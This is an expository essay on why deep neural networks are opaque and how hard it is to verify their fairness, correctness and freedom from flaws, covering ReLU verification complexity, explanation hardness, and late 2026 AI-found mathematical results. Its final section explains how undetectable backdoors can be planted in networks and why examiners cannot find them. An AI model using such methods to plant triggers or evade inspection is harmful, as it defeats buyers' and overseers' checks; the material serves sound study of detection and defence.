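# The Opacity of Deep Neural Networks and the Checking of Fairness, Correctness and Hidden Flaws

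## What a deep network computes and what makes it opaque

A deep neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights or parameters. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers. It starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Hospitals use such networks to read scans, phone makers use them to recognise faces, and chatbots run on very large ones. People often call them opaque, or black boxes. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI system produces a particular output for a given input.

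The difficulty matters most to anyone who has to show that a network is fair, correct or free of hidden flaws. Four obstacles can prevent this. The owner may keep the model secret. People may be unable to follow what it does. A check may take too long to compute, even for a machine. And nobody may have defined precisely what "fair" or "correct" means in the case at hand. People tend to call all four "opacity", but a remedy for one, such as publishing the weights, may do nothing for the others.

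### A network small enough to work by hand

A network is built from units, or neurons. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a unit as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden".

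Suppose the task is to sort toy blocks. The input x₁ is 1 for a red block and 0 for a blue one; x₂ is 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. The output should be 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 1 − h₁ − h₂

For a red box, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The first weighted sum is 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the second is −1, which ReLU changes to 0. So y = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, which is correct. For a blue cylinder, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so y is again 0. For a red cylinder or a blue box, both sums are 0, so y = 1.

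A reader can easily label h₁ "red but not a cylinder" and h₂ "a cylinder but not red". The reader supplies these labels, however, and different weights can produce the same outputs. One alternative uses the hidden units g₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and g₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the output y = 1 − g₁ + 2g₂. A red cylinder now gives g₁ = 2, g₂ = 1 and y = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and the outputs for the other three blocks are also correct. These hidden units count features, and neither corresponds to "red but not a cylinder".

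### What changes with billions of weights

A network that classifies photographs or writes text does the same arithmetic with millions or billions of weights. Each step is still explicit, and anyone with the weights could print every step. But if a network uses a billion weights once each, a reader following one multiplication per second would need almost 32 years to work through the calculation of a single output.

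A large network's computation would be hard to interpret even if someone had time to follow every step. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" with nothing on it marked as turbulence or temperature. A printout of a large network would similarly lack labels for what its numbers represent. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes networks as fully transparent in a mathematical sense, although in general nobody can interpret the mathematical expression in terms of the thing it is about. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, single units tend to respond to odd mixtures of features, and single weights may have no meaning. In 2026, researchers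 still disagreed about how far special tools could recover readable meanings from these mixtures.

Even a complete trace of one output would reveal little about how the network treats other inputs. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that such a trace shows how the system treated one input, and that a model might have a few paths that are easy to follow and many that are impossible.

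### Secrecy, complexity and other senses of the word

Burrell (2016) named three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the systems themselves. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) still uses this list. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if someone owns it and keeps it private, and some models meet both conditions.

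An examiner can try to take apart a model that is complicated but public, because its input variables and form are known, but may not even be able to send questions to one that is simple but private. Rudin argues for replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to follow. She thinks that COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts to predict re-arrest, is simple but private. Outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, so its owner has a reason to complicate it.

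Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, and sorts it by who lacks the relevant knowledge. In "shallow" opacity, a rejected loan applicant, for example, does not know the reasons for the decision, but the bank could find them out. In "standard" opacity, even experts cannot find them out. In "deep" opacity, no analyst could know, whatever the effort. Müller's example concerns data more than networks. Whether somebody can trace an anonymous dataset back to individuals depends on methods not yet invented and on other datasets not yet combined with it.

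Most of the philosophical literature starts from a definition that Humphreys wrote for computer simulations, before the current wave of AI. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear what the relevant elements are. If we divide a computation into a few large steps, a scientist can know the outcome of each, so nothing is opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems to fit networks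 better, because anybody can know the result of a given multiplication in a network without understanding why the network produced its output.

Creel instead distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. An engineer can trace every unit's response to a new image and still lack functional transparency, because she doesn't know what rule the network uses to sort images. Run transparency is especially important for fairness. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, a risk score built on arrest records will be skewed too, and reading the code will not reveal this because the skew comes from how the data were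 produced.

### Where the opacity comes from

Most of these papers assume that networks are opaque. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which of their properties makes them so, and first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameters. The two kinds correspond to two ways a doctor might justify a diagnosis: "this patch on the scan looks like a tumour" for inference, and "your symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer" for training.

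Writers on the subject have blamed five properties:

- size, the sheer number of parameters;
- continuity, since the values inside a network vary smoothly instead of being true or false;
- nonlinearity, which comes from activation functions such as ReLU;
- instrumentality, meaning that hidden units have no fixed meaning;
- incrementality, meaning that training goes through the data in small batches, in some order.

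To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent and checks whether that model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, because another source of opacity might remain. The starting models are a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-else rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the evidence from each feature separately, using probabilities that a person can work out from counts.

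Continuity does not explain the opacity, since Naive Bayes is transparent and already uses continuous probabilities. Nonlinearity does not explain it either, since decision trees are nonlinear, and the block-sorting rule above is Søgaard's example of a transparent tree. A single ReLU is no harder to understand than a tax that starts above a certain income. A short chain of such functions takes more work but can still be understood. Let f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise; then let g = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise. A patient reader can work out that g is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 beyond. A long chain would be too much to work through because of its length, and so its size.

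Many philosophers would blame instrumentality for the opacity of deep networks. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a model semantically opaque to a user if its decisions rest on features that have no meaning for that user. Søgaard answers that science is full of compound quantities. Mass is the product of volume and density, and a decision tree with a node for "mass" is no less clear than one with separate nodes for volume and density. Hidden units become unreadable when they combine too many inputs in too complicated a way, which is again a matter of size. The small block-sorting network supports this, since its hidden units came without labels but a reader could supply them.

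The remaining property, size, is enough to make a model inference-opaque, though many machine learning researchers would disagree. They would say that a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is still transparent, because one can go through the parameters one by one. Søgaard replies with the example of film reviews. If a 50-word review contains four positive words and two negative ones, "these four outweigh those two" is a crude but usable explanation. As reviews get longer, the list of words grows until nobody can hold it in mind, and often no shorter list would be adequate. Size alone does not make a model training-opaque, because each parameter of even a huge Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic of the data.

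Training-opacity comes from incrementality. In most networks, each update depends on the result of earlier updates, so the same data in a different order can produce different weights. Even a network with only two parameters is training-opaque if it was trained on thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded. The exception is a procedure guaranteed to give the same result in any order, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time. Incrementality does not affect inference-opacity. By extreme luck, random initial values could exactly match the weights of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to understand even though one had never seen any data.

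The training procedure itself is clear enough that students write it out in a first course, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes, but this doesn't tell them which examples made a given weight what it is. Stein and Raidl argue that the whole course of training is opaque, not just the finished weights, because training is sensitive to the starting values and the data, and because successive updates feed back into each other. Removing these features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent. Systems in use also get retrained. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls the resulting problem "update opacity" to distinguish it from inference-opacity, which concerns one version of a model at one moment. Similarly, a check applies only to the weights that somebody checked, not to later ones.

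One could object that the five properties cause opacity together, so testing them one at a time misses their combined effect. Søgaard first replies that not all deep networks have all five, since some omit nonlinear activation functions and others use binary weights. This is not very persuasive, because a stack of weighted sums with nothing nonlinear between them is equivalent to a single weighted sum, which is hardly the kind of network the objection is about. The second, better reply is that the literature appears to contain no model that is both small and inference-opaque, however it was built or trained. Søgaard offers this as a bold empirical hypothesis and admits to having no proof that size is the only source of opacity.

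There is a strong case, then, that size makes a network hard to read, but a large model can still be easy to check. A linear classifier with a million weights has more reasons than anyone can keep in mind. Yet if every input may change by at most ε, the most its score can move is exactly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which an examiner can calculate in one pass through the list. That formula no longer applies when there are ReLUs between layers, because units switch on and off as the input changes. So nonlinearity may be a large part of what makes networks hard to check, even if it is not what makes them hard to read.

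The argument also implies a limit on what any short explanation can do. Engineers can sometimes prune 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training, such as a heat map over an image. It is much shorter than the network because it leaves things out. Søgaard compares it to a one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, where a shorter summary carries a greater risk of being unfaithful to the original.

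### Opaque compared to what?

A person whose work a network takes over is also a black box. Søgaard imagines Mary, a doctor who by coincidence has only ever seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses it in Eric, who has bushy eyebrows, and he suspects that she based the diagnosis on them. A complaints board would have trouble checking this. Mary may not know herself, since people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable, and there is no record of what happened in her head or of her training history. A network's computations are all on record, and its training history can be too if the developers keep it. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than humans, but allows that there may be other reasons to prefer a human doctor.

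Zerilli and colleagues (2019) charge that people hold machines to a double standard. Müller answers that nobody is really asking for full transparency. People ask for some justification, and they demand more of it in courts and where safety is at stake than elsewhere. The same standard applies to Mary, since a hospital may well require her to give grounds that a colleague can assess.

The network also has the advantage that an examiner can repeat a case with one detail changed. If the network diagnoses from photographs, the board could submit Eric's picture twice, once with the eyebrows edited, and compare the answers. The board couldn't do this with Mary, because she would remember the patient from the first time.

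### What there is to check, and how

Mary's eyebrow rule is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for a reason that fails elsewhere. Shortcuts are hidden flaws that arise by accident, but somebody can also plant a flaw deliberately, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

Fairness has at least two meanings. Group fairness means that some measured rate is equal across groups, such as the rate at which a risk tool flags people who would not have reoffended. Individual fairness means that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get the same decision. Someone has to choose the rate or the attribute before any check can begin.

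Checking correctness requires a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. The toy blocks have one, but the task of saying whether a scan shows a tumour does not, because nobody can define a tumour in terms of pixel values. Examiners therefore often settle for a narrower requirement, such as that no tiny change to an image may change the answer. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often in a way that people do not notice, to make the model err.

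How much an examiner can do depends on access. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the architecture and all the weights, which removes the obstacle of secrecy but not the other three.

The two block-sorting networks illustrate the difference between a test and a proof. Both give the right answer for all four blocks, so an examiner who tests only those blocks cannot tell them apart. The difference appears when the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, as pixel brightness can, and a specification requires the output to be 1 whenever x₁ = x₂. Someone who knows the weights can work through the cases in which each ReLU is on or off. This shows that the first network computes 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which meets the specification for every input in the range. A proof like this, which covers all inputs in a given set, is called formal verification.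 The second network computes |x₁ + x₂ − 1|. When x₁ = x₂, its output is 1 only at the two corners that the tests covered, and at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 it is 0, so it fails the specification. For image classifiers, researchers often report certified accuracy, which combines testing and proof. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no small change alters the answer.

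When a proof isn't feasible, random testing can still give a statistical bound on how often a model fails on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. If a network failed on one input in 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 independent random tests would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Passing all 3,000 tests is decent evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the inputs in actual use come from the same distribution. But it is almost no evidence against a backdoor. If the trigger is one particular pattern of 64 bits, only about one random input in 18 billion billion contains it.

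## Theory: how hard it is to check or explain a trained network

Even a small input has too many possible values for anyone to test them all. A 28-by-28 image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values, or about 10²³⁶. A computer that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

### What random tests can establish

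Testers therefore check a random sample of inputs. If N independent random tests show no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, because a network with failure rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. The bound is one in 1,000 after 3,000 tests and three in 10,000 after 10,000 tests. At the lower of these rates, a network that reads a million images a day could still fail up to 300 times a day.

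That is useful to know about an ordinary flaw, but not about a rare trigger such as the 64-bit pattern mentioned earlier. If the pattern fills an 8 by 8 corner of the image, the other 720 pixels are free, so more than 10²¹⁶ different images contain it, and the network fails on every one. The chance that 10,000 random images include even one of them is about one in 1.8 million billion. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of finding one would need about 3 × 2⁶⁴ images, which would take 1.75 million years at a million tests a second. The bound of 0.0003 is still correct for random inputs, but an attacker puts the pattern in the corner every time.

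Images made of random pixels look like static, and a network's failure rate on static is of little interest. A tester can sample real handwritten digits instead, but the bound on the failure rate then applies only to digits like those sampled. The rate may change with different pens or a different scanner.

Sampling works much better for checking group fairness than individual fairness, because group fairness is a claim about rates. An examiner with only black-box access can estimate the gap between two groups' error rates to within about 1.4 percentage points, given 10,000 people from each group and a record of their actual outcomes. Individual fairness is a claim about every possible person, just as the claim that no small change to an image alters the answer covers every such change. A single exception refutes either claim, so confirming one requires a method other than sampling.

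### Why the weights do not settle it

An examiner with white-box access can reason about many inputs at once, as in the proof for the first block-sorting network. Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off removes all the nonlinearity, so the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. The examiner can then use linear programming, a standard method, to check quickly whether any input with that on/off pattern breaks the specification.

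Checking is hard because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards but allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many of these patterns never occur. In the first block-sorting network, h₁ is on only when x₁ is larger than x₂, and h₂ only when x₂ is larger than x₁, so the two are never on together. A single layer of 300 ReLUs with one input has at most 301 linear pieces, since each unit switches at most once as the input rises. But with more inputs and layers the number of pieces can grow very fast, and the examiner doesn't know beforehand which patterns matter. There is good reason to think that no method can avoid checking the cases and still work quickly on every network.

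### A logic problem written as a network

The reason comes from a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or", such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

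NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of those that are also quick to solve. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem (polynomial time). 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP.

Katz and colleagues show how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three values in a clause, one ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

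y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three values are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. Without the ReLU, y would be greater than 1 for a clause with two or three true values. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" the formula simplifies to y = 1 − max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂), which is 0 only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the one assignment that makes the clause false.

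The full network has one such unit for each clause and adds up their outputs. With m clauses, the total is m if the input satisfies all of them, and less otherwise. The network therefore meets the specification "the output is always below m" exactly when the formula has no solution. So anyone with a quick method for verifying every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, by writing each formula as a network and checking this specification.

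Deciding whether any input violates the specification is NP-complete. Given such an input, an examiner can confirm the violation by running the network once. If the specification holds, no such input exists, and no known method always gives a short proof that it holds.

The theorem is true, but its original and best-known proof is invalid. A real network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added extra units to exclude any value that isn't close to 0 or 1, but these units don't work. If every variable is 0.5, the extra units don't exclude it, each clause adds up to 1.5, and every y equals 1, whatever the formula was. *Reluplex* would then count an unsolvable formula as solved. A specification can easily fix this by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 for each input x between 0 and 1, because the expression is 0 only at the two ends. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even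 for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) gives a corrected construction and also proves that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer and for very simple specifications. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fills another gap by proving that a violating input, if there is one, never needs so many digits that checking it would take too long.

The same argument extends to individual fairness with a small addition. Let S be the number of clauses that an applicant's yes-or-no answers satisfy, let a be a protected attribute that is 0 or 1, and let the network's output be max(0, S + a − m). If S is below m, the output is 0 for both values of a. If the answers satisfy all m clauses, the output equals a. So the attribute affects somebody's decision exactly when the formula has a solution, and checking individual fairness for every possible applicant is as hard as 3-SAT.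 For a single weighted sum, the examiner need only check whether the weight on the attribute is zero.

### The cost of explaining a decision

Instead of a proof about every input, an examiner might ask only why the network decided one case as it did. The answer can also be hard to compute. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model on yes-or-no inputs. One problem it considers is finding the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision. Another is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the rest take.

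Both are easy for a perceptron, which is a single weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose a bank approves a loan if

5 × job + 4 × savings + 2 × homeowner − 3 × past default

is at least 5. An applicant with a job, savings and a house, and no past default, scores 11. If the bank knew nothing about her, the worst possible score would be −3. Knowing that she has a job raises the worst case by 5, to 2, and knowing that she has savings raises it by another 4, to 6. That is enough for approval, so "she has a job and savings" is a sufficient reason. It is also a smallest one, because no single feature raises the worst case to 5. To find the smallest change, the bank goes down the same list from the heaviest weight: losing the job leaves her with 6, and losing the savings too leaves her with 2, so the answer is two changes. In both cases a computer only has to sort the weights, which it can do for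 a million features in about a second.

The second kind of model is a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which branches may rejoin. The smallest change is again easy to find, by working backwards from the answers and recording at each question the fewest changes that would lead to the other outcome. However, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete.

The third kind is the multilayer perceptron, a basic deep network. Finding the smallest change is NP-complete for these networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because a computer has to search through the possible sets of features and also verify, for each set, that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the decision, which is itself a verification problem. This task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and most theorists believe that even a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly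 could not solve such problems efficiently.

| Model | Smallest change | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision diagram | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

These results only partly support the common view that simple models are easier to explain than deep networks. Flowcharts are a standard example of a transparent model, yet one of the two questions is harder to answer for a flowchart than for a perceptron. A reason that is easy to compute can also be useless to a person. In a perceptron with a million features, the smallest sufficient reason might contain 200,000 of them, which is the same problem Søgaard raises about long film reviews.

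Other researchers try to explain a network by finding circuits, which are sets of units inside it that can produce some behaviour on their own. A circuit with thousands of unnecessary units is a poor explanation, so its size matters. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that, for multilayer perceptrons, finding the smallest circuit that reproduces an output is intractable under standard assumptions, even for a single input. Many versions of the task stay intractable even if the researcher accepts a circuit that is only approximately the smallest. So a tool that finds circuits in reasonable time cannot, in general, guarantee that they are close to the smallest possible size.

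Finding a circuit takes little computation if the requirement is weaker. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it produces the behaviour and contains at least one unit that it can't do without. To find one, a researcher can list the units in any order and consider switching them off one after another. The behaviour is present when all the units are on and absent when all are off, so at some point in the list, switching off one more unit destroys it. A computer can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range to search, which takes about ten runs for a network of 1,000 units. The circuit that remains may still be large, but the researcher knows for certain that it needs one particular unit.

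### P versus NP in December 2026

All of these hardness results assume that P and NP are different classes, which nobody has proved. If they are the same, NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Examiners could safely ignore the missing proof for decades, but it deserves a closer look in late 2026 because AI systems settled two related questions within a month.

The exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, is that any method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows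 like n log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n. The running time is therefore less than exponential but still far more than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and verifying networks is still NP-complete.

OpenAI's algorithm doesn't speed up any actual check either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the version with the best running time tries every assignment on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size.

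A faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster method for networks. According to Computational Complexity, the new algorithm does not help with Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given target, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A network with only two ReLUs can encode Subset Sum. Let the weights be the numbers on the list, let each input be 0 or 1, and let s be the weighted sum and t the target. The output max(0, s − t) + max(0, t − s) is 0 exactly when the chosen numbers add up to t. So for networks with yes-or-no inputs and large weights, some verification problems are as hard as they were before October. Many estimates of how long other hard problems must take relied on the exponential time hypothesis and no longer have proofs, though they may still be right.

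The second result was evidence for P ≠ NP. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result and raised it to 96% after the November one.

P versus NP was still open in early December. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP, and quotes Aaronson's feeling that a proof "is not far". Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), predicts that neither people nor machines will find a proof in his lifetime. One of his reasons is that a proof would have to show that no choice of weights lets an efficient neural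 network solve an NP-complete problem, and researchers barely understand why networks can do what they already do.

### Whether hardness rules out guarantees

It may still be possible to guarantee things about individual deep networks under these theorems, even if P ≠ NP. The theorem on verification rules out a method that is quick on every ReLU network, but it doesn't determine how long a check takes on the particular network that a hospital or an aircraft maker wants to use. Computational Complexity notes that programs for NP-complete problems could work well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that a proof of P = NP might yield only an algorithm too slow to be useful. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of their aircraft networks despite the 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, because their program could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

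No theorem shows that training produces networks that are easy to check, and a network with billions of weights could be far too large for methods that work on networks of 300 units. The worst case also matters more for some flaws than for others. There is no particular reason to expect a shortcut learned in training to be where it is hardest to find, but somebody who plants a backdoor can choose the weights with the examiner's methods in mind, and may well aim for the worst case.

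Recurrent networks, which process sequences of any length by feeding earlier results back in at each step, are even harder to check in theory. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) include an undecidability result for them, which means that no program can answer the verification question correctly for every such network, however long it runs. This result, too, is about all such networks at once, so checking a particular one can still be possible. Similarly, no program can decide for every piece of software whether it will eventually stop, but programmers still prove that particular programs do.

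A proof by machine also doesn't require anybody to understand the network. Bollig gives a good example for seeing this, a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 1.13x₂ − 0.1x₁)

h₃ = max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

y = 0.07 + 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃

It is not obvious what this network computes. For the inputs 3 and 2 the output is 3.049, for 4 and 9 it is 9.026, and for 4 and 93 it is 92.79, so a reasonable guess is that it roughly returns the larger input. Suppose the specification is that, for inputs between 0 and 10, the output must be within 0.1 of the larger one. A computer can check this by going through the on/off patterns, which doesn't require knowing what h₂ stands for. Only three patterns matter here, and within each the error is a weighted sum, so its extreme values lie at the corners of the region. The output is never more than 0.006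 below the larger input, but it can be as much as 0.853 above it, which happens when the inputs are 10 and 0 and the output is 10.853. This counterexample shows that the network violates the specification. If the specification had allowed an error of 0.9, the same calculation would have proved that the network meets it.

The check depended on somebody guessing that the network was meant to find the larger number. Classifying animal photographs presents the same problem as the tumour scans, and Bollig adds that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Neither faster verification nor a proof that P = NP would provide that definition.

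A network can also be hard to check even when it is easy to read. In the networks that encode 3-SAT, every hidden unit has a plain meaning, such as "clause 17 is false", and the weights on the inputs are all 1, −1 or 0. A reader can work through any single run by hand. But with a few thousand variables and a hard set of clauses, the best available programs might run for centuries without finding out whether the output ever reaches m. If a future tool correctly labelled every unit of a large trained network, people could read that network in the same way but might still be unable to tell whether it ever breaks its specification.

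## Theory: what can be proved about finding a hidden backdoor

Cryptographers model the search for a hidden backdoor as a guessing game. Suppose a hospital buys a network from an outside firm. A coin toss decides whether the firm uses an honest training procedure or a tampered one that also gives the firm a secret key to a backdoor. An examiner receives the network without knowing the result of the toss and has to say which procedure produced it. Random guessing is right half the time, and a backdoor is undetectable if no examiner can do noticeably better.

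The result depends on whether the examiner has black-box or white-box access and on how much time the examiner has. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time examiner does barely better than chance, even though one with unlimited time might succeed. It is statistically undetectable if even unlimited time wouldn't help, because the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of networks. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two procedures give to the same set of outcomes. At a distance of 0.02, the best possible examiner is right 51% of the time.

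### Backdoors that no examiner can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that any classifier can contain a backdoor that no efficient black-box examiner can detect, if secure digital signatures exist. They also proved that certain networks with one hidden layer of random units can contain a backdoor that no efficient white-box examiner can detect. This second result assumes that either some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or a problem about finding hidden clusters in random graphs is computationally hard.

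Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a class of deep networks can contain a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even with all the weights in view. The class has three conditions:

- the first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input;
- the later layers roughly preserve distances;
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

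For any input, the key holder can produce a different one that the network treats as almost identical. Honestly trained networks of this kind have such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently if lattice problems are hard. The weights therefore contain almost no evidence of tampering for an examiner to find, since the tampered network differs mainly in that the firm knows its secret key.

The guarantee is weaker for networks of realistic size. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers, the total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound of 0.01 would require 10,000-fold compression. The demonstration network compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which gives a bound of about 0.57. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for future work. They also point out that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 is flawed because someone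 without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Undetectable backdoors also limit the certification of robustness. Suppose an honest training procedure produces networks that resist all small changes to their inputs, and a tampered version lets the key holder flip any answer with a small change. A sound certification tool never certifies the tampered networks as robust. If the tool is efficient and the backdoor is undetectable to white-box examiners, the tool can almost never certify the honest networks either, since otherwise an examiner could use it to tell the two kinds of network apart. This limit applies only to training procedures for which such a backdoor exists.

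In the white-box results, the firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers and demand a proof that the firm followed the agreed procedure. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than training the model, and the proof doesn't help a buyer who relies on the firm's expertise to choose the procedure.

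### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. If P = NP, secure digital signatures do not exist, and the computational results fail. Part of the statistical result would still hold, because the bound on the distance needs no assumption. The firm's tampering would remain undetectable, but outsiders might be able to find the same kind of input pairs without the key.

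The lattice assumptions were tested on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. One describes a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind used in the current US standards for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

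The backdoor proofs rely on assumptions about unstructured lattices that, on the public evidence, still stand. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on these lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had found separate weaknesses, which a US National Security Agency advisory had referred to. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found no public record, as of 5 December, of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

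### Judging one input at a time

Even if an examiner can't tell whether a network has a backdoor, a defender may be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a different game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function from some class, such as decision trees of limited size.
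2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger but may differ from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

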